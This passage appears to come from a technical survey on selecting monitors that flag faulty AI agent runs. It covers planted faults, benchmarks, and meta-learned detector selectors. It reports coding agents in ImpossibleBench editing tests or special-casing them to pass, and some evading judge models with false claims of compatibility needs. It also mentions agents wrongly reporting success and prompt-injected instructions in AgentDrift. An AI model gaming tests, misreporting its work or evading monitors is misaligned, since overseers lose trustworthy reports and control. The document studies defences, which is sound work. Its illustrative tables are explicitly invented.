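Suppose a customer returns a \$45 kettle. The agent looks up the order, checks the delivery date, reads the returns policy, refunds \$45 and confirms the refund. The retailer makes five faulty versions of this run:

- **Skipped step:** the agent refunds the kettle without checking the delivery date.
- **Repeated loop:** it sends the same refund three times.
- **Wrong argument:** it refunds \$450.
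- **Plan for another task:** it cancels the customer's latest order instead of refunding the kettle.
- **Out-of-scope access:** it opens a neighbour's order before making the refund.

The retailer is considering the loop and access monitors described earlier, along with text distance. In the version with three refunds, the loop monitor's score rises from 0 to 2, the access monitor's stays at 0, and text distance rises from 0.21 to 0.23. The retailer repeats this with 20 seeds and compares the faulty runs with 20 held-out trusted runs. The table shows invented AUROCs.

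| Planted fault | Loop monitor | Access monitor | Text distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Repeated loop | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Wrong argument | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plan for another task | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Out-of-scope access | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Text distance has the highest average only because of one fault, the plan for another task. Without that fault, it would average 0.56 and the other two would each average 0.62. The wrong-argument row is probably more useful to the retailer than the averages. It shows that no candidate detects a refund of ten times the right amount, so the pool needs another monitor, such as one that compares each refund with the price paid.

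### Combining several rankings

Each planted fault gives a different ranking of the monitors, and the operator may also have rankings from internal metrics. Goswami and colleagues had 17 rankings for each dataset: nine from different types of injected anomaly, five from prediction error (how badly a detector forecasts or reconstructs the data) and three from centrality. Injection worked best of the three approaches and centrality worst.

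They combined rankings with the Borda method, a voting rule. If ranking $k$ puts monitor $i$ in place $r_k(i)$ out of $N$, the monitor gets $N - r_k(i)$ points, and the monitor with the most points over all $M$ rankings wins. In the retailer's table, with tied monitors sharing points, text distance gets 7 points and the other two get 4 each. Without the plan for another task, text distance would still win by 5 points to 3.5, even though it would have the lowest average AUROC. The Borda method ignores the size of each lead, so a monitor that is slightly better than useless on most faults can beat one that is excellent on a single fault.

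Goswami and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance that the Borda method puts two given monitors in the wrong order:

$$2e^{-M\epsilon^2/2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a positive constant, so the bound falls as the number of rankings grows. The proof assumes that the rankings are independent and that each is more likely than not to order any two monitors correctly. If $\epsilon$ were 0.5, five rankings would give a bound above 1, which is uninformative, and it would take 30 rankings to bring the bound below 0.05. The retailer's five rankings are also unlikely to be independent, since they all come from the same 20 seeds.

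A more robust version first discards outlying rankings. It measures how much the combined ranking disagrees with the individual ones, then repeats the calculation with each ranking left out. If leaving one out greatly reduces the disagreement, that ranking is probably bad. In the simplest variant, the operator uses only the ranking that influences this measure least. These methods assume that most rankings are good. If the retailer's real failures were all leaks, the method could discard the out-of-scope ranking, the only one that favours the right monitor.

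Goswami and colleagues used some labels when they tested these methods. They combined only five of the nine injection rankings, and they used labels to find out which five worked well. But they used the same five for every dataset, and propose using them on new data too.

### Continuing the run after the fault

Changing one step of a finished run can leave the rest inconsistent. If the retailer deletes the delivery-date check, the agent's closing message may still mention a date it never looked up. After a real mistake, the agent may also get an error message, try again or apologise, and a monitor may detect these consequences more easily than the mistake itself.

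In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plant failures with a method they call perturb-and-complete. They start from successful runs in a public collection that covers reasoning, mathematics, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks. They change one step, preferably in the middle of the run, and a language model writes the rest so that it follows from the error. Because they know which step they changed, they don't need to label the fault's location by hand.

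The planted faults are of three kinds. In the first, the agent reasons wrongly or calls a tool incorrectly. In the second, it reaches the goal but wastes steps on loops or detours. In the third, it carries on when the task is impossible or already finished. To produce the third kind, testers might remove a tool that the task requires, or insert a message that the task is complete and instruct the agent to ignore it.

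The resulting dataset, TrajBench, has 63,484 runs, half of them anomalous. When people reviewed 500, they agreed with the fault category in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%. Liu and colleagues used TrajBench to train a small open model, TrajAD, which detected anomalies with an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the best of four models without this training. TrajAD also picked the right step and gave a roughly matching description of the error in 54% of cases, while the others did so in at most 9%.

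These results show how well TrajAD finds faults created by the same method as those in its training data. When Liu and colleagues left the simulated physical tasks out of training, TrajAD's F1 on them was 0.83, compared with 0.84 when they were included, but the kinds of fault were the same in both cases. If the retailer trains one monitor on planted failures, it should compare that monitor with the others on faults created by a different method.

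A written continuation may also be unrealistic, because real tools might return something else or the agent might notice the mistake and correct it. Running the real agent from the altered step in a test environment avoids this problem. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes a version in which the agent restarts at a random step with a prompt describing the error it should make. The run counts as a failure only if the task then fails. *AgenTracer* (2025) likewise counts a fault only if it turns a successful run into a failed one.

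This requirement removes runs in which the agent recovers. If the agent skips the delivery-date check but does it two steps later, the test shouldn't penalize a monitor for treating the run as normal. But the operator needs to define failure broadly enough to include leaks. An agent that reads a neighbour's order and then issues the correct refund has completed its task, so checking only the refund would remove the run despite the leak.

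### Trajectory Guard and the missing normal runs

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained a neural network monitor on 5,752 good sequences of agent steps from two public datasets. The network has two training objectives. The first is to give each sequence a vector close to that of its own task and far from those of other tasks, so that a plan for the wrong task stands out. The second is to compress and rebuild each sequence, which should be harder if the steps are unusual or in a strange order.

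GPT-5 created the failures for testing by adding one to three wrong steps to good sequences. In one example, a telecoms customer wants to check roaming charges, add international calling, upgrade a phone and move a landline. The faulty version adds steps to search for new apps and check for scheduled tower maintenance. Advani set the alarm threshold using other failures made the same way, and acknowledges that relying on GPT-5's anomalies risks circularity.

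Trajectory Guard had an F1 of 0.88 on one dataset and 0.94 on the other, where the numbers of good and faulty sequences were roughly equal. Three standard unsupervised methods scored 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69 on the two datasets combined. Flagging every sequence would have scored 0.63, higher than two of those three methods.

Language-model judges also did well, with an F1 of up to 0.95. They did much worse in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, where agents wrongly reported success. The models and tasks differ, but an irrelevant check for tower maintenance is probably much easier to spot than a refund that never went through. An operator who tested judges only on inserted steps could greatly overestimate how well they detect other failures.

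Advani also tested the monitor on failures from two outside sources. It caught 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Precision on these logs is uninformative because they contain no normal runs, so even a monitor that flagged everything would have 100% precision.

We can estimate precision on the outside systems only by assuming a false alarm rate. Trajectory Guard's precision and recall on the planted failures imply that it flagged about 5% of good sequences. If it did the same on the outside systems, its precision would be about 15%, assuming 86% recall and a 1% base rate. If it flagged half of the good runs, precision would be below 2%, but the published recall would be the same. A higher false alarm rate is plausible, since Advani found that precision fell on sequences of more than ten steps.

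### Tasks that cannot be completed honestly

An operator can also set the agent a task whose outcome reveals whether it misbehaved, instead of editing a run. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from two public benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the instructions. In one task, the correct count is 2 but the altered test expects 3. The agents had instructions to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, so any solution that passed the tests violated those instructions. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer.

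A language model made the changes, so some tasks might still have been solvable. For the more complex benchmark, SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran the changed tests on the original correct solution and on an empty one. They removed any task where either solution passed, which eliminated 8.8% of tasks with one altered answer and 3.4% of those with two contradictory answers.

The agents cheated often enough to provide many labeled failures. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer. Zhong and colleagues collected 2,371 cheating runs from SWE-bench and 193 from LiveCodeBench, a simpler benchmark, and showed them to two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. Some agents got past the judges by claiming that a change was needed for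 compatibility with older code.

To measure false alarms, they also ran the judges on successful solutions to the original tasks. They read some of the flagged solutions and found that most really did cheat, so the share flagged is only an upper limit on the false alarm rate.

The retailer could do something similar with a simulated customer who demands a refund a week after the return window closed. If company policy allows no exceptions, any refund is a failure, and each run can be labelled by checking the order database. The agent would decide to make these late refunds itself, which is hard to achieve by editing a transcript. The comparison runs should be ones in which the agent refused the same request. Otherwise a monitor could do well just by recognising customers who ask for late refunds. Simulated customers may still write differently from real ones, which could change how well text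 distance works.

### Traces left by planting

A monitor can score planted failures highly for reasons unrelated to the fault. In Advani's examples, every faulty sequence is longer than the original, so a monitor that only counts steps would rank the faulty version higher. Comparing monitors with transcript length, as Naagarajan and Streif did, would help detect this problem. If length alone separates the retailer's planted failures from its trusted runs, the test largely measures sensitivity to length.

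Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, looked for such traces in their own dataset of 12,536 runs, all written by a language model. In many of the runs, an agent reads a web page, email or record containing an attacker's instructions. Of the texts with such instructions, 28.9% mention an address at the same invented domain, ext-audit.com. They attribute this partly to the single worked example in each prompt.

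Names predicted attacks even better. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested a lookup that doesn't use the agent's behaviour, only the people and companies named in a run, to predict whether it was attacked. It was right 86.1% of the time, compared with 55.8% for always guessing the more common answer. In the email tasks, where attacked and normal runs shared the same names, its accuracy fell to 47.7%.

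A monitor fitted only on trusted runs can't learn that ext-audit.com means an attack, but it may still give a run a high score because the address is new. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend replacing names with placeholders and hiding suspicious addresses and amounts. They also include harmless runs that look suspicious, so a monitor can't do well by flagging alarming words. As another control, the retailer could have the same language model rewrite a step in some trusted runs without introducing a fault. If a monitor also gives these runs high scores, it is probably reacting to the rewriting.

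People still need to check some of the labels. Pinjari and Saint-Germain used the model that wrote the runs to review them, and it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 harmless but suspicious ones. In a manual check of 1,200 runs from the whole dataset, 99.6% had correct labels.

### The list of faults decides the winner

Even realistic faults can lead to the wrong choice if they are the wrong kind. If a share $w_k$ of the planted failures have fault $k$, a monitor's overall AUROC is

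$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_k w_k\,\text{AUROC}_k.$$

Which monitor wins the retailer's test depends on the mix of planted failures. Text distance narrowly won when the five faults had equal shares. If half the planted failures were loops and the other four faults shared the rest equally, the loop monitor would win easily, with 0.74 against 0.61 for text distance and 0.56 for the access monitor.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) shows that a monitor's detection rate can vary widely by type of fault. Across several sets of agent runs, the main monitor caught 48% to 100% of planted loops but at most 20% of cases where a tool returned the wrong document. Dubey also compared two detectors on 1,002 planted failures. One predicts each step from earlier ones and adds up small prediction errors, while the other measures how far each step is from normal. The first caught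 273 failures that the second missed, and the second caught 57 that the first missed, so the choice of detector determined whether a third of the failures raised an alarm.

The results also depend on how many steps follow the fault. The predictor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher than the distance detector's when at most three steps followed, and 40 points higher when at least nine did. An operator who plants faults early in long runs therefore gives the predictor an advantage. In an outside dataset that Dubey used, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of going wrong.

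Real failures may not be on the operator's list. *DataTrace* (2026) compares planted faults with ten real incidents in data pipelines, and the two sets had no fault category in common. Nearly all the real incidents were silent logic errors. Three language models still ranked in the same order on both sets at finding the causes, but this would happen by chance one time in six. A more capable model may also be better at finding most kinds of fault, whereas a loop monitor has no such general advantage over an access monitor.

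Fung and colleagues' results suggest that subtle failures are especially hard to imitate. Testing on anomalies made by blending images identified the best of ten detectors in 109 of 200 tasks with birds and 62 of 102 with flowers, where the real anomalies were other species. On industrial products with small defects, it identified the best detector in only 2 of 27 tasks, and testing on cut-and-paste anomalies did so in 3, about as many as a random choice would get. Unrelated photographs were such obvious anomalies that most detectors had an AUROC close to 1, so the test could hardly rank them.

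Knowing the system can help in choosing which faults to plant. Goswami and colleagues found that changing the speed of a recording worked well as a planted anomaly for breathing data, where slow breathing is a common real problem. The retailer could start from its refund rules and privacy policy and plant a violation of each. It should report results separately for each fault, since a monitor that catches every double refund but no leaks may have the same average as one that does the opposite.

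## Selectors trained on labeled datasets from elsewhere

A learned selector relies on anomalies in other people's data, so the operator doesn't have to guess how the agent will fail, as they do when planting failures. Its developers run every candidate on many labeled datasets and record how well each one does. Given a new dataset without labels, the selector finds past datasets that resemble it and predicts which candidate will do best. Researchers built all the selectors described below for tables of numbers or time series, not for agent runs.

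### Three past datasets and four monitors

Suppose three companies share labeled runs of their own agents. One agent changes airline bookings, one repairs software and one works at a bank's help desk. The table below, whose numbers are invented, gives the AUROC of four monitors on each company's runs. It also gives each dataset's average number of steps per run, divided by 40, and the share of tool calls that open a customer record.

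| Dataset | Steps | Record calls | Step count | Loop monitor | Text distance | Access monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Software | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Bank | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Retailer | 0.20 | 0.45 | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The simplest rule is to pick the monitor with the best average over all past datasets, which is the loop monitor with 0.69. Another rule is to copy the winner from the most similar dataset. The retailer's two numbers are 0.16 away from the airline's, 0.25 from the bank's and 0.92 from the software company's, so this rule picks step count, the winner on the airline's dataset. If the retailer instead averages each monitor's scores on the two nearest datasets, the airline's and the bank's, text distance wins with 0.71.

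Three sensible rules therefore pick three different monitors. None picks the access monitor, which would be best if the retailer's agent leaks addresses. The two numbers measure what an agent normally does, which may be a poor guide to how it fails.

### Predicting performance from a dataset's features

Zhao, Rossi and Akoglu (2020), in *Automating Outlier Detection via Meta-Learning*, replaced these simple rules with a trained one, called MetaOD. It works in five steps:

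1. Run 302 candidates, built from eight detection methods, on every labeled dataset. Record the average precision of candidate $j$ on dataset $i$ as $P_{ij}$.
2. Compute features of each dataset. Some are ordinary statistics, such as the variance and skewness of its columns. Others come from running four fast detectors and measuring, for example, the largest gap in their sorted scores.
3. Give each dataset a short vector $U_i$ and each candidate a vector $V_j$ of the same length, chosen so that the products $U_i \cdot V_j$ rank the candidates correctly.
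4. Train a random forest to predict $U_i$ from the features of dataset $i$.
5. For a new dataset, compute the features, predict its vector and pick the candidate with the largest product.

The third step is matrix factorisation, a technique that online shops use to recommend products. A new dataset is like a new customer who has not rated anything. Suppose the features place the retailer's runs at (0.6, 0.5). A monitor at (0.8, 0.4) then scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.68, and one at (0.3, 0.9) scores 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.63, so MetaOD would choose the first.

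Since only the top pick matters, MetaOD doesn't try to reproduce every number in the table. If $r_{ij}$ is the place of candidate $j$ in the predicted ranking for dataset $i$, training maximises

$$\sum_i \sum_j \frac{2^{P_{ij}} - 1}{\log_2(1 + r_{ij})}.$$

The denominator is smallest for the candidate in first place, so the sum is largest when the best candidates come first. A candidate's place changes in whole steps, which makes the sum hard to optimise, so Zhao and colleagues use a smooth approximation.

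MetaOD was tested in an easy setting and a hard one. The easy setting had 100 datasets in 20 families of five, so MetaOD could learn from relatives of each test dataset. Its picks were statistically indistinguishable from the fourth-best of the 302 candidates, with an average precision of about 0.20, compared with 0.15 for isolation forest. The hard setting had 62 unrelated datasets. There, MetaOD's picks beat random choice but were comparable only to the 58th-best candidate and were not significantly better than always using isolation forest (p = 0.11).

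The simple rule of using whatever worked best on the most similar dataset beat using whatever had the best overall average in the setting where the datasets were closely related, but did worse in the setting where they were not. The retailer would therefore need to know whether the other companies' agents resemble its own to choose even between these two rules.

MetaOD's practical advantage is speed. *Automatic Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, a later paper on the method, reports that it selects from more than 300 candidates in less than a second. Only the four fast detectors have to run on the new data before the selection.

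### Comparing datasets by how the candidates behave

Two datasets can have nearly identical normal cases but quite different outliers. Most of MetaOD's features would then be similar, even though the datasets need different detectors. *Toward Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and Akoglu, 2022) addresses this with ELECT, which treats two datasets as similar if the same candidate detectors do well on both.

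ELECT measures the similarity of two datasets by comparing the gap between each pair of candidates on one dataset with the gap on the other. It divides the smaller gap by the larger and makes the ratio negative if the candidates rank in opposite orders on the two datasets. The similarity is the sum of these ratios divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it lies between −1 and 1.

In the invented table, step count beats the access monitor by 0.23 on the airline's runs and loses to it by 0.22 on the bank's. This pair of monitors contributes −0.96 to the similarity between the airline and the bank, which is −0.63 over all six pairs. Yet these two past datasets have the closest features, so a selector that relied on features would treat them as near neighbours.

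Nobody can calculate the gaps on a new dataset without labels, so ELECT estimates them. It uses three internal metrics based on agreement, including model centrality and HITS, and a model that learned from labeled datasets how these metrics relate to real gaps in performance. The selection then runs in a loop:

1. Run a small, varied set of candidates on the new data.
2. Estimate the gaps between them and find the past datasets with the most similar gaps.
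3. Choose one more candidate to run, favouring those that did well on these past datasets or whose results varied widely.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the list of similar datasets stops changing or time runs out.
5. Pick the candidate with the best average on the similar datasets, whether or not it has run on the new data.

For the third step, let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of a candidate's performance on the similar datasets, and $\mu^*$ the best mean among the candidates that have already run. ELECT chooses the candidate with the highest expected improvement,

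$$\sigma\,[u\,\Phi(u) + \varphi(u)], \qquad u = \frac{\mu - \mu^*}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard bell curve. A candidate whose mean equals $\mu^*$ gets 0.04 if its standard deviation is 0.1 and 0.08 if it is 0.2. The more variable candidate is more useful to run because its result says more about which past datasets are really similar.

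Zhao and colleagues tested ELECT with 297 candidates and let it run at most 50 of them on each new dataset. On 39 independent datasets, its picks were comparable to the 55th-best candidate and significantly better than isolation forest. They ranked 90th on average, against 99th for MetaOD's, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.28). ELECT was also not significantly better than choosing directly by model centrality (p = 0.14) or HITS (p = 0.21). It took about 47 seconds on average, while those two methods could take up to ten minutes because they need scores from all 297 candidates.

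ELECT showed a much larger benefit in a controlled test. Zhao and colleagues made three versions of each of ten datasets, each with a different kind of artificial outlier. The versions of one dataset had similar features but needed different detectors. ELECT's picks ranked 55th on average, while every selector that relied on features averaged worse than 130th. A random pick would average 149th, so the features were almost no help in choosing a detector.

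For every test dataset, ELECT's labeled collection included nine others with the same kind of outlier, an advantage an operator might not have. If none of the three companies' agents had ever leaked data, measuring similarity more accurately wouldn't help the retailer find a monitor for leaks.

### Copying the nearest dataset's best detector

Zhao and colleagues' two selectors combine results from many past datasets. *Meta-Learning for Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Optimal Transport* (Singh and Vanschoren, 2022) introduces LOTUS, which uses only the past dataset whose overall shape is most like the new one's and reuses the detector and settings that worked best there.

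The comparison uses optimal transport, which measures the least effort needed to rearrange one pile of points into another. Ordinary versions require both datasets to have the same columns. LOTUS uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares distances inside each dataset instead. Let $A_{ii'}$ be the distance between points $i$ and $i'$ in the first dataset, $B_{jj'}$ the distance between points $j$ and $j'$ in the second, and $T_{ij}$ the amount of weight that moves from point $i$ to point $j$. The method looks for the plan $T$ that minimises

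$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'} (A_{ii'} - B_{jj'})^2\, T_{ij}\, T_{i'j'}.$$

The total is low if points that are close together in one dataset are matched to points that are close together in the other. Exact calculation is too slow for large datasets, so LOTUS uses an approximation whose running time grows in proportion to the number of points. Before the comparison, it transforms each dataset into statistically independent components.

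Singh and Vanschoren took 46 tables from a public benchmark and spent two hours per table searching for the best detector, with the labels available. They then treated each table in turn as new. They put the probability that LOTUS is a better selector than MetaOD at 74.2%. The two were closer when compared table by table. Of the 42 tables on which both methods worked, LOTUS had the higher AUROC on 21, MetaOD on 18, and they tied on three. Some differences were large, in both directions. On speech data LOTUS scored 1.00 and MetaOD 0.43, while on a set of email connections LOTUS scored 0.27 and MetaOD 0.52.

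LOTUS also beat seven standard detectors with default settings, but some of the margins look suspiciously large. On data about yeast proteins, the standard detectors had AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.49, while the detectors chosen by the two selectors both scored 0.91. The selectors choose from much the same methods with different settings, and the settings seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. The comparison between LOTUS and MetaOD is probably more informative.

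Relying on the single nearest past dataset is risky if none is close. LOTUS always finds a nearest dataset, which Singh and Vanschoren acknowledge may not be similar enough. They advise against treating the distance as an absolute measure of similarity, so the retailer would have no natural cut-off for rejecting the match.

### Treating selection as classification

Given enough past examples, a selector can learn to recognise which detector suits which data, much as an image classifier learns to recognise animals. Sylligardos, Paparrizos and colleagues (2025), in *MSAD*, did this for time series such as heartbeats, server loads and motion sensors. They trained the selectors as follows:

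1. Run 12 detectors on each labeled series and label the series with the name of the most accurate one.
2. Cut the series into windows of equal length and give every window that label.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the window.

For a new series, the classifier gives each window a probability for every detector. The selector averages these probabilities over the windows, or counts each window as a vote for its most likely detector. It can then use only the top detector, or run the top $k$ and average their anomaly scores, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

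The study tests 234 configurations on more than 1,980 series. The configurations include 128 selectors, built from 16 types of classifier and eight window lengths, along with the 12 detectors, two points of comparison and multi-detector versions of the four best selectors. Accuracy is measured by VUS-PR, which is similar to average precision but tolerates small errors in where an anomaly begins and ends. On new series from familiar datasets, the best selectors were up to 2.3 times as accurate as the best single detector and 1.9 times as accurate as an average of all 12. Combining four detectors was 7.5% better than the best single pick.

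Selectors with neural networks also chose different detectors for series with isolated odd points than for series with odd stretches, even though they had no information about anomaly types. This is encouraging, but the test series already contained the anomalies, which the selectors could have used to choose. If the retailer's agent hasn't yet leaked any data, its runs contain no leaks for a selector to use in the same way.

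The advantage largely disappeared on unfamiliar data. When Sylligardos and colleagues trained on 15 datasets and tested on the sixteenth, selectors that picked one detector did worse than the plain average of all 12 and barely better than the detector that had done best on the training data. The two strongest selectors matched the average once they combined five detectors, so they mostly saved computing time. Both the selectors and the average beat the best detector from training on some sensor data, but neither did on one set of heartbeat recordings.

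### Looking up similar series without training a selector

RAMSAD is the most recent of these designs and in some ways the simplest, since it trains no selector. *Retrieval Over Training Similarity search-based Model Selection for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Panourgias, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of labeled series that records how 32 detectors performed on each. To choose a detector for a new series, RAMSAD looks up similar series in the library and averages each detector's results on them.

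The new series may be long, so RAMSAD cuts it into segments and turns each into a vector with a pretrained time-series model. It finds the $k$ closest library segments for each one. Several of these may come from the same library series, which gets the score

$$\frac{\text{average distance of its matched segments}}{\text{share of the new series' segments that it matches}}.$$

Lower scores are better. A library series with an average distance of 0.2 that matches half of the segments scores 0.4. One with an average distance of 0.3 that matches all of them scores 0.3, so it ranks ahead. RAMSAD takes the best $k$ series, six by default, and picks the detector with the highest average performance on them.

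A sudden spike may be a fault in one setting and normal rush-hour traffic in another. To account for this, Panourgias and colleagues add an optional step to the comparison. They train a small network to bring segments closer together if their datasets have similar written descriptions. A new series needs no description, and the training never uses the detectors' results.

The tests cover 870 series from nine domains, of which 619 formed the library and 251 were new. The table shows average VUS-PR. In the out-of-domain tests, the selectors could not use any series from the same domain as the new one.

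| Method | Same domains in library | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|
| RAMSAD, one detector | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| SATZilla, the best trained selector | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Average of all 32 detectors | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The average uses no past data, so a change of library can't affect it. Its mean out of domain is higher than RAMSAD's, although Panourgias and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in rank between the two. RAMSAD did slightly better than the average when it combined ten detectors, and it ran almost five times as fast. Methods that picked a detector without labeled data did much worse than the average. The best of them, which tested detectors on artificial anomalies, scored only 0.40 even in the easier setting.

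RAMSAD still beat SATZilla in new domains when its library was cut to 62 series, a tenth of the original number. The choice of pretrained model mattered more than library size. With six neighbours and no descriptions, eight pretrained models scored from 0.67 to 0.75 in familiar domains but from 0.39 to 0.56 in new ones, where four of them were clearly worse than SATZilla's 0.50. The same model did best in both settings, so testing on labeled data would have identified it.

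Panourgias and colleagues did not test data that change over time, such as an anomalous pattern that gradually becomes normal. The refund agent that grew more generous after a good review would be such a case. They also say that RAMSAD doesn't apply where no labels exist at all, because someone has to label the library.

### Pretrained detectors and language models

Another response to the selection problem is to build one detector for every dataset. *FoMo-0D* (2024) describes a neural network for tables of numbers, trained on a large collection of synthetic datasets. Given a new dataset, it scores the cases in a single pass, without further training or tuning. The paper presents this as eliminating model selection.

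Using only this network does remove the choice of detector. But the network learned what outliers look like from its designers' synthetic examples, so it still depends on an assumption about failures, now made when designing that data. According to the paper, researchers are likely to turn from designing detectors to designing better synthetic data. An operator would also want to compare the network with step count or text distance before relying on it, so it becomes one more candidate to choose from. RAMSAD's 32 detectors already include pretrained ones, among them a network that needs no further training.

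A language model can also choose the detector, as PyOD 2, a software package for outlier detection, allows. In RAMSAD's tests, Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, chose poorly on its own. Given descriptions of each series as statistics, images or text, it scored between 0.28 and 0.42, below the 0.64 from averaging all the detectors. When it also received five similar series from the library with each detector's results, it scored between 0.66 and 0.72.

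Most of the useful information therefore came from the library, and RAMSAD did slightly better by simply averaging it. A newer language model might do better unaided. Such a model might also be more useful for agents than for sensor readings, because it can read the retailer's refund policy and suggest which violations to look for. That would help build the pool, but wouldn't show which monitor detects those violations best.

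### What a selector for agents would need

Nobody appears to have published a learned selector for agent monitors. The designs above would carry over fairly easily, except that the table of past results they need is missing. For example, RAMSAD could treat a company's collection of runs as the series and each run as a segment, and use a text embedding model to compare runs.

Each row of that table requires a collection with both failures and good runs, including enough trusted runs to fit the monitors. The selectors above learned from dozens of datasets or hundreds of series. If reviewers spent 14 minutes on each run, labelling 60 collections of 200 runs would take 2,800 hours. Tests with automatic outcome checks avoid most of this work, but only for failures the checks can detect.

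Several public collections could supply part of the table:

| Collection | Runs | Main limitation as training data for a selector |
|---|---|---|
| Naagarajan and Streif's τ-bench runs | 660 | One main agent and two kinds of task |
| Advani's τ²-bench runs | 9,876 | Many agents, but closely related tasks |
| Who&When | 184 | Failures only, so no false alarm rate or AUROC |
| TRAIL | 148 | Few runs, with labels for errors inside them |
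| TrajBench | 63,484 | Planted failures |
| AgentDrift | 12,536 | A language model wrote every run |

Cho and colleagues' twelve public datasets come closest to the variety a selector needs, because they include successful and failed runs from different kinds of agents. But the study scored these runs only with features based on automata and simple measures such as length, so someone would still have to run the full pool of monitors on all of them. Activation distance would be hard to include because transcripts don't contain the model's activations. To get them, researchers would have to run the agents again or feed the transcripts back through the same models, which is possible only if the models are open.

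Advani's runs come from eight families of models. Splitting them by family and task would produce many rows but make the table look larger than it is, because the rows would resemble MetaOD's families of related datasets, where selection was easy. A fair test would hold out whole kinds of task, and preferably whole kinds of failure, because the retailer's agent may differ from the library in both.

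Naagarajan and Streif's results allow a very small test of this sort. If the retailer has no access to activations, it could look at the other monitors with separate results for each kind of task and pick the one that did best on the airline tasks. That would be step count, which had an AUROC of 0.585 on the retail tasks. Text distance did best there, with 0.612, so the loss in AUROC is only 0.027. Using the retail winner on the airline tasks gives a loss of 0.075. Two kinds of task with the same agent are far too few to train a selector, but a company that runs many agents could add a row to the table whenever it audits one.

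## How often selection methods fail in large benchmarks

Naagarajan and Streif's two kinds of task are too few to show how often a selection method picks a bad monitor. Several groups have tested selection methods on dozens or hundreds of datasets, though never on agent runs. They hide the labels, let each method pick a detector, and use the labels to compare the pick with simple alternatives, such as choosing at random or always using the same detector. Most selection methods look much weaker in these comparisons than in the papers that introduced them.

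### 297 candidates on 39 tables

Earlier tests of internal metrics had involved only two or three detectors at a time. Ma and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison, testing their 297 candidates on 39 public tables of 129 to 49,534 rows. Their random baseline is the candidates' average performance, which is what an operator could expect from picking one at random. Their other baseline is the average performance of the 81 versions of isolation forest, which was already a popular default.

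| Selection method | Mean average precision | As good as the candidate in place |
|---|---|---|
| Excess-Mass | 0.322 | 115 |
| IREOS | 0.335 | 99 |
| Random choice | 0.342 | 144 |
| Xie–Beni | 0.354 | 127 |
| Iterative ensemble | 0.371 | 81 |
| UDR | 0.379–0.384 | 93–109 |
| HITS | 0.397 | 95 |
| Model centrality | 0.395–0.404 | 81–89 |
| Isolation forest, random settings | 0.399 | 84 |

The last column comes from a statistical test. Using the labels to pick the 83rd-best candidate on each table would give significantly better results than isolation forest, but picking the 84th-best would not. The ranges cover different ways of measuring how similar two rankings are.

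None of the metrics that rate each detector separately was significantly better than random choice. This includes Xie–Beni and the nine similar indices, even though they were calculated using the true number of outliers. Two of the ten were significantly worse than random.

The agreement metrics all beat random choice, but none was significantly better than isolation forest. Ma and colleagues conclude that none of the methods would be useful in practice, because an operator would have to run 297 detectors to do about as well as with one.

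The results are slightly better by AUROC. IREOS beats random choice (0.730 against 0.704, p = 0.006), and model centrality is significantly better than isolation forest, though the gain is tiny (at most 0.771 against 0.763).

A good selection method could have done much better than always using isolation forest. On 28 of the 39 tables, at least one other detection method had a higher average precision, sometimes by a wide margin. On a table of vowel recordings, isolation forest averaged 0.13 and a detector based on angles between points averaged 0.69. On the musk table, which describes molecules, isolation forest averaged 0.99 and the angle-based detector 0.04. An operator who always used isolation forest would do reasonably well on average but very badly on some data, and wouldn't know which data.

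### 70 variants on 308 time series

In *TSB-AutoAD*, Liu, Lee and Paparrizos (2025) ran a larger comparison on time series from nine domains, including web services, heartbeats, factory equipment and finance. They tested 20 automated methods in 70 variants. Some pick one detector, some combine the scores of several, and some use the detectors' output to train a new one. Methods designed to learn from labeled data could use 762 labeled series. All methods then had to work without labels on 308 other series.

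The pool had 32 detectors for series with one variable and 23 for series with several. Liu, Lee and Paparrizos used the labeled series to find good settings for each detector, so the selection methods were not tested on badly configured detectors. An operator without labels couldn't tune detectors this way and would have a worse pool.

More than half of the variants did worse on average than random choice. Three quarters did worse than the globally best detector, the one with the best average rank over all the test series. The second comparison is a little unfair because finding that detector, unlike choosing at random, requires the labels of the test series.

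The table counts the series on which each method was more accurate than the two baselines.

| Method | Wins over random choice (of 308) | Wins over globally best detector |
|---|---|---|
| SATZilla, familiar domains | 277 | 218 |
| SATZilla, new domain | 201 | 159 |
| MSAD, familiar domains | 268 | 209 |
| MSAD, new domain | 204 | 162 |
| Average of all detectors' scores | 268 | 213 |
| HITS | 197 | 166 |
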